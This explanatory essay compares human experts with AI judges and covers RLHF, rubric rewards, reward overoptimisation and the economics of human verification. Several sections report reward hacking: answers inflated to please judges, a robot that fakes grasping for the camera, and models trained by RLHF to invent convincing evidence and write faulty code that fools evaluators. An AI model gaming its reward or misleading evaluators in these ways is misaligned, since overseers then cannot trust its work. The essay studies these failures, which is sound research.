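Dawes knew of one published study in which experts did better than models of their judgment. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the models then did better than the officers they were based on. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time.

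### Bail decisions

Most of these experts were making predictions for a researcher, whereas bail judges make them in real cases. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail judges' decisions with a machine-learning program. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this study and later ones. The judges in Kleinberg's sample could legally consider only whether defendants would flee or commit another offence. In simulations, the program's recommendations could have reduced either crime, which mostly meant failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

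Researchers checked predictions against what defendants did after release, which nobody can observe for defendants who stayed in jail. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but one has a gang tattoo that isn't in the data, and the judge jails him and releases the other. If researchers assume that the jailed man would have behaved like the released one, they may underestimate his risk. The judge's decision will then look like a mistake, and the program will look better than it is. Editors create the same problem when they reject manuscripts that nobody then publishes.

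Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem because courts had assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The extra defendants whom lenient judges released suggested how people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. The researchers had no outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so they repeated the simulation under different assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

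The judges did worst with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%, and they gave too much weight to the current charge. As in Goldberg's study, a model trained to predict the judges' decisions, rather than the defendants' behaviour, would have outperformed the judges, in this case by reducing crime more.

Other studies are more favorable to judges, and they suggest that an algorithm's advantage depends partly on which algorithm is used. Rambachan used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors. Replacing judges with an algorithm where they made such errors improved the results, but whether it was better to replace every decision depended on how one weighed the harm of jail against the harm of crime. Ben-Michael and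 colleagues compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based score used in US courts, and found that the score made more errors.

Angelova and colleagues found that some of the 62 judges they studied outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose case files mentioned aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges more often jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses predicted little. Both groups used information the algorithm lacked, and the researchers needed outcome data to tell whose extra information was useful.

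### Essays written for the grader

Students can write essays to suit a scoring program more easily than defendants can change their criminal records to suit one. Automated essay scoring systems are trained on essays that people have already marked. They learn which features, such as length and vocabulary, go with high marks, and treat the human mark as the correct answer. In 2012, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared several such systems with human graders and found that the systems agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

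Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, thought automated essay-scoring systems were rewarding the wrong things. In 2014 he and a group of students built the Babel Generator, a program that took up to three keywords and produced a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long words. A commercial scoring system gave an essay it wrote about privacy 5.4 out of 6.

The lens model helps explain how both results could be true. Nearly all the essays in an ordinary sample make sense, so a human grader's ability to recognise nonsense adds almost nothing to accuracy, and C can be close to zero. Once writers tailor their essays to the scoring system, long words stop being a sign of a good essay, and the ability to recognise nonsense becomes valuable. A comparison on ordinary work can therefore make the human contribution look worthless shortly before people need it. The same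 can happen when developers train an AI to earn high scores from a model of human judgment.

### Contests in research and writing

Recent studies have compared AI with experts on judgments closer to those an overseer of advanced AI would make. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2025), Luo and colleagues tested 171 neuroscientists and a set of language models on pairs of abstracts, one genuine and the other the same abstract with its results changed. The neuroscientists picked the genuine abstract 63% of the time, and the language models averaged 81%. The test counted the published result as correct. Some published results are wrong, so a model could gain points by knowing what journals tend to publish.

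*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) compares human experts with a language model at predicting which of two AI research ideas would work better, as measured by benchmark results from published papers. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. A language model trained for the task and connected to a search tool was right 64% of the time. Research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, is a standard example of tacit expertise, but it did not show in the experts' results on this test. However, they were reading short descriptions and could not try anything out.

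Experts may rate an idea differently once it has been carried out. In a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, expert reviewers rated research ideas from an AI as more novel than ideas from human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from one source or the other. When reviewers judged the finished projects without knowing whose ideas they were, scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones. Judged by these later scores, the first reviewers had been too generous to the AI. But the standard of correctness in this case was the opinion of other experts, which could be wrong too.

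Literary contests have no later outcome against which to check the judges. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduates of creative writing programmes and AI models imitate well-known authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the AI had worked only from written instructions. After the researchers trained a model on an author's books, the experts preferred the AI's version. Because the experts' own preference was the standard, the experiment shows that AI can please expert readers, but not whether it judges writing better than they do.

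A test of AI as a literary judge needs another standard, and researchers often use popularity. *LitBench* (2025), by Fein and colleagues, contains pairs of short stories from Reddit and uses readers' votes to decide which is better. The best general-purpose model they tried agreed with the votes 73% of the time, and reward models they trained on such pairs reached 78%. Because these scores measure agreement with Reddit's voters, an editor with better taste than the voters could easily have scored lower than the models.

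## Training AI on human verdicts

A reward model that agrees with readers' votes 78% of the time can rank stories, and a developer can also use its scores to train another model to write stories that score well. This training can run through far more drafts than any panel of readers could. It turns a judgment that nobody can put into words into a training goal. Scoring then becomes harder, because the reward model learned from ordinary stories and must now score stories from a model trained to get high scores.

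### From comparisons to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. One of their tasks was teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and a training procedure adjusts it to earn more reward. Three processes ran at the same time:

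1. The robot practised, and the training procedure adjusted its movements to raise the score that a reward model gave them.
2. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was closer to a backflip. The person could also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. The reward model adjusted its scores to fit all the comparisons so far.

The robot learned to flip repeatedly and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it practised for about 70 simulated hours meanwhile, so the reward model scored almost all of its attempts. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a backflip by hand. The robot trained on that formula also managed to flip, but much less elegantly, because the formula left out part of what people could see.

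The reward model gives each output a score, r, and the difference between two scores predicts which output a person will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose a reward model scores one draft of an article 1.2 and another 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that an editor will choose the first draft with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the editor's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the editor picks the first draft and 1.31 if the editor picks the second, in which case training lowers the first score and raises the second. If three editors in four prefer the first draft, the gap settles near 1.1,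 where the formula gives 75%.

The scores therefore measure how often people prefer one output to another, whatever their reasons and whether or not they are right. Goldberg's models of psychologists had the same property. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make careless mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

Developers later applied the method to language models, using pairs of written answers instead of video clips, and called it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

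### Specifying, verifying and comparing

The AI researcher Jason Wei turns Karpathy's point about verifiable tasks into a law in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. For Wei, a task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

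- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. He also says that a benchmark failing any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Benchmarks therefore underrepresent tasks that are hard to verify, and AI's success on benchmarks is weak evidence of how it will do on those tasks.

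A reward model supplies three of the five conditions for almost any task that people can judge. It works fast, can score many outputs at once, and gives each one a number. It can't create agreement where people disagree, and its scores track quality only as well as the human verdicts it was trained on. But it can reward each attempt automatically, as Karpathy requires, which makes the distinction between tasks that machines can verify and tasks that people can only judge less clear. Developers can train AI on a task that nobody can specify and no program can check, provided people can compare two attempts at it.

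### Rubrics as rewards

A reward model gives no reasons for its scores. Developers can make some of the reasons explicit with a rubric, a written list of criteria, and have an AI judge decide which criteria an answer meets. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift from overall verdicts to such lists. Experts write some of the lists, and AI models generate others.

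*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical scoring rule, in which the reward is the weight of the good features present plus the weight of the bad features avoided, divided by the total weight. An editor's rubric might give 3 points for an opening that states the subject, 3 for putting the argument in order, 2 for naming a source and 2 for avoiding factual errors. An otherwise faultless draft that names no source earns (3 + 3 + 2)/10, or 0.8.

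*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that automatic checking is a special case of this rule, in which the rubric has a single criterion that a program can test. A task can also be partly verifiable. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images and sorted the criteria by whether they had an exact answer. For those that did, such as the time shown on a clock, one AI model extracted the value from the response and a program compared it with the correct one. An AI judge assessed the rest. They hid the correct value from the extracting model so that it could not copy it, and hid the image from the judge so that it could not work out an answer that the response never gave. Their method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 4.7 points over the original model. It beat training on checkable answers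 alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data.

Other results come from tasks where little can be checked. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write short fiction, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge first compared pairs of stories on one criterion, and the researchers added another every 100 training steps. Three professional annotators, each comparing 500 pairs, preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. The training used no human verdicts, although people had chosen the criteria. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the method improved the model's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training on a fixed rubric.

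The choice of judge matters about as much as the decision to train. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model with the same rubrics but five different AI judges. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, and the trained copies scored between 0.296 and 0.339. A copy trained with a pair of judges scored 0.364 when the researchers gave more weight to the more confident judge and ignored answers on which the two strongly disagreed. Averaging two judges' scores did not beat using the better judge alone.

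The fiction result is the strongest of these because people made the final comparison. In Liu and colleagues' study, one of the five AI models used as judges in training also graded the HealthBench answers.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Liu and colleagues noticed that their models' answers were getting longer. About 4% of answers reached a cap of 4,000 characters before training, and 97% did after training with one of the judges. AI judges often favour long answers, and they may be bad at noticing when an answer is too long. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a judge on 100 invented chatbot conversations. The judge was right about factual accuracy 87% of the time but caught only 14% of the answers that were too long. Once Liu and colleagues had noticed the problem, they could fix it by penalising length. With the penalty, answers from a model trained with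 another judge shrank by half and scored slightly higher.

Motwani and colleagues saw a similar process when they trained a model on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, so the researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this effect. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then either selected answers that the small models scored highly or trained a model to produce them. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the small models' scores kept rising.

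In the simplest version, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write, and α and β depend on the reward model. (Formally, d is the square root of the KL divergence, which here equals log n − (n − 1)/n.) The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from a larger number makes the result worse. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

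Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance. Half of any gain in the score is then real, so true quality still rises, though more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues inferred that either the noise was unusual or something else was wrong. A likely candidate is consistent error, such as a bias toward long answers, which does more harm as training pushes further in that direction. Consistency helped Goldberg's models, but it is a drawback under this kind of pressure because training can keep exploiting the same mistake.

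More human verdicts help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, comparisons carry information only about the answers people compared, so training can do no better than find the best of those. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The ceiling on improvement is proportional to

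√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of answers relevant to a given question, and K is the amount of optimisation, equal to d² in Gao's formula. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the second limit by only about 38%. The predicted pattern closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although an AI model again supplied the verdicts.

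### What a rubric leaves out

Rubrics have the same problem. An AI judge may misapply a rubric, or correctly apply an incomplete one. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two cases by training models on medical and scientific questions and having a panel of three stronger AI models re-mark the answers.

A weak judge misapplied the grading criteria more often as training went on. On medical questions, the whole panel at first rejected 39% of the credits the judge had newly awarded, and by the end it rejected 65%. Often the judge gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a strong judge, the panel rejected between 15% and 21% of new credits, and the share did not grow during training.

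The strong judge did not solve the second problem. Using the rubric, the panel of three AI models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

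Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what people and AI models put into rubrics. In their rubrics, about 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and about 9% to things it should avoid or get right. A rubric writer can easily list the facts a good answer needs but can't list every way an answer could be bloated, misleading or beside the point. The evidence is a correlation, and the researchers have not yet tested this explanation by changing the weights.

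Polanyi would have expected a written list to fall short, but AI models gave the overall verdicts that exposed the rubric's gaps. The study supports keeping a judge that looks at the whole answer, but it doesn't show that the judge has to be human. No people compared the two models' answers, so the panel's preference for the original could be a bias its members share.

### Training that misleads human evaluators

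In all these experiments, another judge noticed that the score had gone wrong, but human evaluators may not. OpenAI reported an early case in 2017. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it looked to the evaluators as though the robot was holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

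*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training leads models to mislead people reading text and code. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

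The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to evaluations of similar arguments and the other to the public's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. People in a pilot study had mostly run a couple of simple tests, so the researchers imitated this by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests.

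| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the first case, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. They did not put in less effort after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

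Training made the models' errors harder to detect. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but afterward the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Before training, faulty programs usually failed the first test.

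When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The researchers also tested a detector that monitors a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models in this study.

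The models were small and are now old, and evaluators with more time or better tools might have done better. But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on evaluations of similar arguments by people with no time limit still became more misleading to evaluators who had one.

Later work is consistent with this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got top marks from evaluators, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) became more common. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies the idea to references. An answer with an invented citation looks well sourced until somebody checks the citation, but the usual process for collecting preferences skips this check because it is expensive.

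### Copying a judge and resisting pressure

Most evidence that AI can judge as well as people comes from ordinary outputs. Essay-scoring programs passed tests on ordinary essays before the Babel Generator fooled one of them. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria before training, yet the panel unanimously rejected up to 28% of the credits the judge newly awarded during training on scientific questions. The two percentages measure different things, but the first was little help in predicting the second. A judge can agree with experts on ordinary work and still be unreliable once a model has been trained to score well with it.

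Wen and colleagues' evaluators failed this harder test too, so the results do not favour human judges over AI ones. They do suggest that different mistakes need different remedies. Sometimes the reward model makes a mistake that a person would see at once. When Christiano and colleagues trained a system to play the video game Pong using only human comparisons from the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training generally prevented this kind of failure, so fresh human verdicts are useful here, even from people with no special skill.

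If the person makes the same mistake as the reward model, more verdicts of the same kind reinforce the mistake. Wen and colleagues could check for such mistakes because each passage had a correct answer and each program had a full set of tests. An editor's verdict on a draft can't be checked in either way, so a developer who keeps collecting such verdicts and sees approval rise can't tell from them alone whether the drafts are getting better or the editors are getting easier to fool.

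## Economic models of who should do the checking

Training on human verdicts can make AI's mistakes harder for people to spot. Comparative advantage could still be a reason for people to do the checking, even where AI would do it better. Several newer economic models deal more directly with how much checking will remain for people.

### When the worse checker should check

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or check 50, while a person can write 1 or check 5. The AI is better at both tasks. But in the time each needs to check one report, the AI could write 2 reports and the person only a fifth of one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in checking and should do it.

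If every report needs one check, an AI working alone produces the most by spending 20 minutes of each hour writing and 40 checking, which yields 33.3 checked reports. If a person helps with the checking, the AI can spend longer writing, and the total rises to 36.7. If the person wrote reports instead, the total would be only 33.7.

Some writers extend this reasoning to AI far more capable than people. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the familiar comparison of people to ants, and the view that even a vastly superior AI would gain from trading with people because its time would always have other uses. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, the economist Christian Catalini also expects people and machines to gain from trade, because they will have different strengths.

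The argument depends on AI time being scarce. The person's five checks in an hour save the AI six minutes. If an hour of AI time costs $1, an employer could rent another copy for those six minutes for 10 cents, so the person's hour of checking is worth 10 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage but can't live on 10 cents an hour. If extra copies cost nothing, the person's checking would be worth nothing.

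The argument from comparative advantage also assumes that a human check is as good as an AI check. Suppose one report in ten contains a serious error, and the AI catches 90% of these errors while the person catches 60%. Bringing in the person still adds 3.3 reports an hour, but it also lets through about 0.18 more errors an hour. If one missed error does more harm than about 18 reports are worth, the AI should do all the checking. If the person instead catches errors that the AI always misses, an employer could want the human check even if it reduced output. That would be a good reason to keep the person, but it is separate from comparative advantage, which can raise output without ensuring that anyone catches the errors.

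### Prediction and judgment

People would have a stronger claim to the job of checking if they supplied something that AI could not. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, argue that recent AI has made prediction cheap, where prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing. A decision also requires somebody to work out what each possible outcome is worth, which they call judgment.

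Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. An AI can estimate the chance of fraud, but the bank also has to know how much it loses by approving a fraudulent payment or refusing an honest one. Suppose the bank earns $2 on an honest payment and loses $180 on a fraudulent one. If refusing an honest customer costs $18 in lost goodwill, the bank should approve payments with less than a 10% chance of fraud. If refusing costs $43, the threshold rises to 20%. The bank should therefore approve a payment with a 15% chance of fraud in the second case but not in the first, although the prediction is the same.

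The economist Andrea Prat thinks more data would not settle such questions. *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (Prat, 2019) gives the example of a university that uses AI to predict applicants' grades. The university still doesn't know how admitting people with high grades affects its long-term goals, such as producing inspiring and ethical graduates. Applicants will also adapt to whatever the AI rewards, so past data become a poorer guide.

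Economists call two things complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. In the 2019 model, prediction and judgment can be either, depending on how hard the judgment is. Suppose an editor can run a safe article worth 6 or a risky one worth either 10 or 0. The risky article's value depends on whether a rival magazine covers the same subject, and the editor has not yet worked out that value in either situation. All possibilities are equally likely. Thinking through one situation takes time, which multiplies the value of the eventual decision by a fraction λ.

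If an AI predicts what the rival will do, the editor only has to think about the predicted situation. Half the time the risky article turns out to be worth 10, and otherwise the editor runs the safe one, which is worth 6, so thinking yields 8λ on average.

- If λ is below 0.75, 8λ is less than 6, and the editor should run the safe article without thinking.
- If λ is between 0.75 and about 0.94, prediction and judgment are complements. The prediction directs the editor's effort to the situation that will actually arise.
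- If λ is above 0.94, they are substitutes. An editor this quick would be willing to think through both situations anyway, and the prediction removes the need.

In their 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues distinguish between the ability to spot hidden opportunities and the ability to spot hidden costs. Without a good prediction, a cautious decision-maker chooses the safe option and would change the plan only on learning of an opportunity. A good prediction leads the decision-maker to take more risks, so only the discovery of a hidden cost would change the plan. Better AI should therefore raise the value of finding problems, which is most of what overseers do.

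The same paper is less encouraging about how much people will oversee. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the more decisions people watch, the less well they judge each one. People then do best to watch only the decisions where judgment matters most and leave the rest to the machine, including some they would have improved. If high-stakes decisions become more common, people should watch a narrower range of decisions so that they can judge those well.

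*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) presents a later model and makes a bolder claim for people. It argues that full automation may become less likely as tools improve, because automating the whole process would mean fixing human judgment in advance. The model adds "opportunity judgment", the ability to notice that a piece of work could be better. If a worker finds another improvement with probability γ each time, and each improvement is worth M, the expected gain is γM/(1 − γ). This is M for a worker with γ = 0.5 and 9M for a worker with γ = 0.9, so a tool that raises M from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the first worker's output and 9 to the second's.

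All this work assumes a role for people. The 2019 paper states that only humans can exercise judgment, because AI then had no way of inferring what people value beyond basic experiments in closed settings. Reward models now make a version of that inference when they use people's choices to estimate how much people will like an answer. Catalini and colleagues object that the 2025 argument is also weaker for an AI that can find improvements for itself and adjust its judgment as it goes.

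### The measurability gap

In place of a fixed boundary between prediction and judgment, Catalini and colleagues compare two costs for each task. The cost to automate it is

a = H/(K × N)

where H is the complexity of the task, K is the available computing power and N is the stock of knowledge, including firms' private records. Firms automate the task when a falls below the human wage. The cost to verify the result is

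c = w·t/S

where w is the checker's wage, t is the delay before the truth shows, and S is the checker's experience. People can affordably verify the task if c is below a budget, B, which depends on how much the deployer stands to lose from a mistake.

In an example with invented numbers, a publisher is deciding whether to buy a novel. If H is 20,000, K is 10 and N is 20, the cost to automate is 100. An editor's wage is only 50, so the editor keeps the job. It takes two years, or about 4,000 working hours, for the publisher to learn how the book sells. If the editor's experience is 20, the cost to verify is 50 × 4,000/20, or 10,000. The publisher has budgeted only 2,000, so it can't afford to automate the decision or to verify it.

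The two thresholds divide work into four zones. The last column of the table imagines an economy with ten equally important tasks.

| Zone | Affordable to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | 3 |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | 1 |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | 2 |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably verify. In this example it is 0.7 − 0.5, or 0.2. That understates the danger, because three tasks in ten are in the Runaway Risk Zone. The subtraction offsets one of them with the artisan task, but being able to check a craftsman's work doesn't make unchecked AI safer. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap differs from the share of tasks in the zone, but use the gap as their main gauge of risk. They expect the gap to widen because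 computing power can grow much faster than human experience.

Hiring better checkers may not help. If wages rise in proportion to experience to the power 1.5, an editor with four times the experience earns eight times as much. Even if that editor works four times as fast, each check costs twice as much.

The verification formula treats the whole wait for results as a cost. An editor may spend only an afternoon on a manuscript, but Catalini and colleagues reason that whoever approves it remains responsible until the sales figures arrive. That makes sense for an insurer but fits ordinary checking less well, because one editor can wait for the results of fifty books at once. The formula also has no term for checks that miss errors. In the model, a task counts as verified once a person can affordably check it, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators checked the answers and still approved most of the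 wrong ones.

### The Codifier's Curse

Catalini and colleagues model the Codifier's Curse, in which experts' verdicts help train their replacements, through the stock of knowledge. This stock grows with research and with a term β·T, where T is the time people spend on unmeasured work, including checking, and β is the rate at which digital systems capture that work.

Suppose the publisher records its editors' decisions about novels until N rises from 20 to 50. The cost to automate falls from 100 to 40, below the editor's wage of 50, so the publisher now has a reason to let the AI choose. Verifying a choice still costs 10,000, so the task has moved from the Pure Tacit Zone to the Runaway Risk Zone.

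The publisher could reach the Safe Industrial Zone by finding out sooner whether a book will succeed. If advance orders revealed this within 400 hours, verification would cost only 1,000. But advance orders are a proxy for lasting sales, and an AI that learned to maximise them might choose novels that attract many advance orders but don't keep selling.

Experts can't easily escape the curse by keeping quiet, because if one editor refuses to supply verdicts, another with similar experience can take the money. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. They also expect automation to reduce the supply of future experts by removing the junior work that people learn from.

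Agrawal and colleagues described much the same process in 2018. They noted that when a person overrules a machine because of a hidden drawback, the decision becomes data, and that with enough of this data, prediction can replace judgment. They thought this replacement would be slower where events are rare or people keep information private, and that workers might sabotage the training.

The mechanism is plausible, and Goldberg's models of psychologists already showed that a machine can learn from verdicts that the people giving them can't explain. But the β·T term measures only the hours people spend judging, so an hour of bad verdicts lowers the cost of automation as much as an hour of good ones. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting data "ground truth", a term that fits a lawyer's correction of a plain error better than an editor's guess about sales two years away.

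Catalini told Farsight that professionals' appeals to taste or judgment as protection from AI are "mostly cope". But he also expects high-value human work to concentrate in frontier research, in fields that depend on social consensus, and among people who define what is worth caring about. This work includes judgments of taste, so the two claims are hard to reconcile unless he is exempting only judgments that set a standard, not those that apply one.

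### Checks that become machine work

The prediction that people will keep the unmeasurable checks is partly true by definition. When a check becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass an automatic test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution, the work that machines do, so any checking left to people must be unmeasurable. The definition does not determine how much checking that will be.

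Machines can already do a lot of checking in some fields. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which one researcher directed a small group of AI agents for five weeks. The agents produced software, a verified compiler and a processor design that was sent for manufacture. A program checked their mathematical proofs, and no person reviewed them. The project's log of caught errors ran to number 256, and no incorrect proof reached the final record. Catalini and colleagues would have counted much of this checking as human work a few years earlier.

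The researcher still had to decide what to build. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models this remainder, with human effort on a new and hard-to-check task proportional to

(n + v) × E

where E is the size of the task, n is the share of it that is new, and v is the cost of checking each unit. If E is 100, n is 0.2 and v is 0.3, the effort is 50. Perfect automatic checking removes v and leaves 20, because knowing whether an answer is right doesn't tell anybody what to ask for. People would then be specifying work more than overseeing it.

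Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also separates doing work from evaluating it. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, assumes that a fixed fraction of evaluation stays human however capable AI becomes, because people can't fully delegate certification and liability. That is again an assumption, but it leads to a useful formula for the share of output that gets a check:

share = m + (1 − m) × capacity/load

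Here m is the share of output that machines can check, capacity is the amount of human checking available, and load is the amount of human checking the output would require. If m is 0.2 and people can handle half the load, the share of output that gets checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If AI then doubles the volume of output, that share falls to 40%. If machines can check everything, it stays at 100%.

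Gan looked for this pressure at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The number of reviews has kept up with submissions, at about four per paper since 2021, but reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers report less confidence. Shorter reviews could have other causes, but they suggest that a shortage of checkers may first make checks less thorough. Gan's job data don't yet show an effect of AI. In every period since 2012, employment has grown more slowly in white-collar occupations that consist mainly of execution, with no break in the trend after 2022.

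Checking could also stop suddenly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. Because checking takes effort, a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can change which option is best. Staff might then check carefully until a slightly better AI arrives, and hardly at all afterwards.

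### AI that checks AI

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to respond to a shortage of human checkers by using AI checkers as computing gets cheaper. They warn that this will create false confidence, because an AI checker may have learned from the same data as the AI it checks and so may accept its mistakes.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, AI systems drift away from what people want at a rate proportional to the measurability gap. When AI does the checking, they multiply this rate by a penalty, κ, which they assume is much greater than 1. If AI checks reduce the gap from 0.2 to 0.05, for example, drift falls when κ is below 4 and rises when it is above 4. Whether AI checking reduces drift therefore depends on the value of κ, which the model takes as given.

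AI models don't share all of each other's errors, and how many they share has to be measured. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of stronger models caught many of a weak judge's mistakes, but only a change of instructions exposed what the rubric had left out. People can also share an AI's blind spots, especially after the AI has trained on their approval. To show that human checks are worth their cost, researchers would have to compare the errors that people and another AI catch in the same work.

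### Human checking and economic growth

If a person has to check every report, a reviewer who can check five an hour can approve no more than that, whether AI writes a hundred or a million. Catalini and colleagues think human checking will be a bottleneck like this in much of the economy. They argue that even if AI automated 99% of execution, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight would hold back growth. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the paper in *Import AI 447* as a serious attempt to think about an economy in which machines do most of the work. He summarised its conclusion as a shift of human effort towards monitoring and verification.

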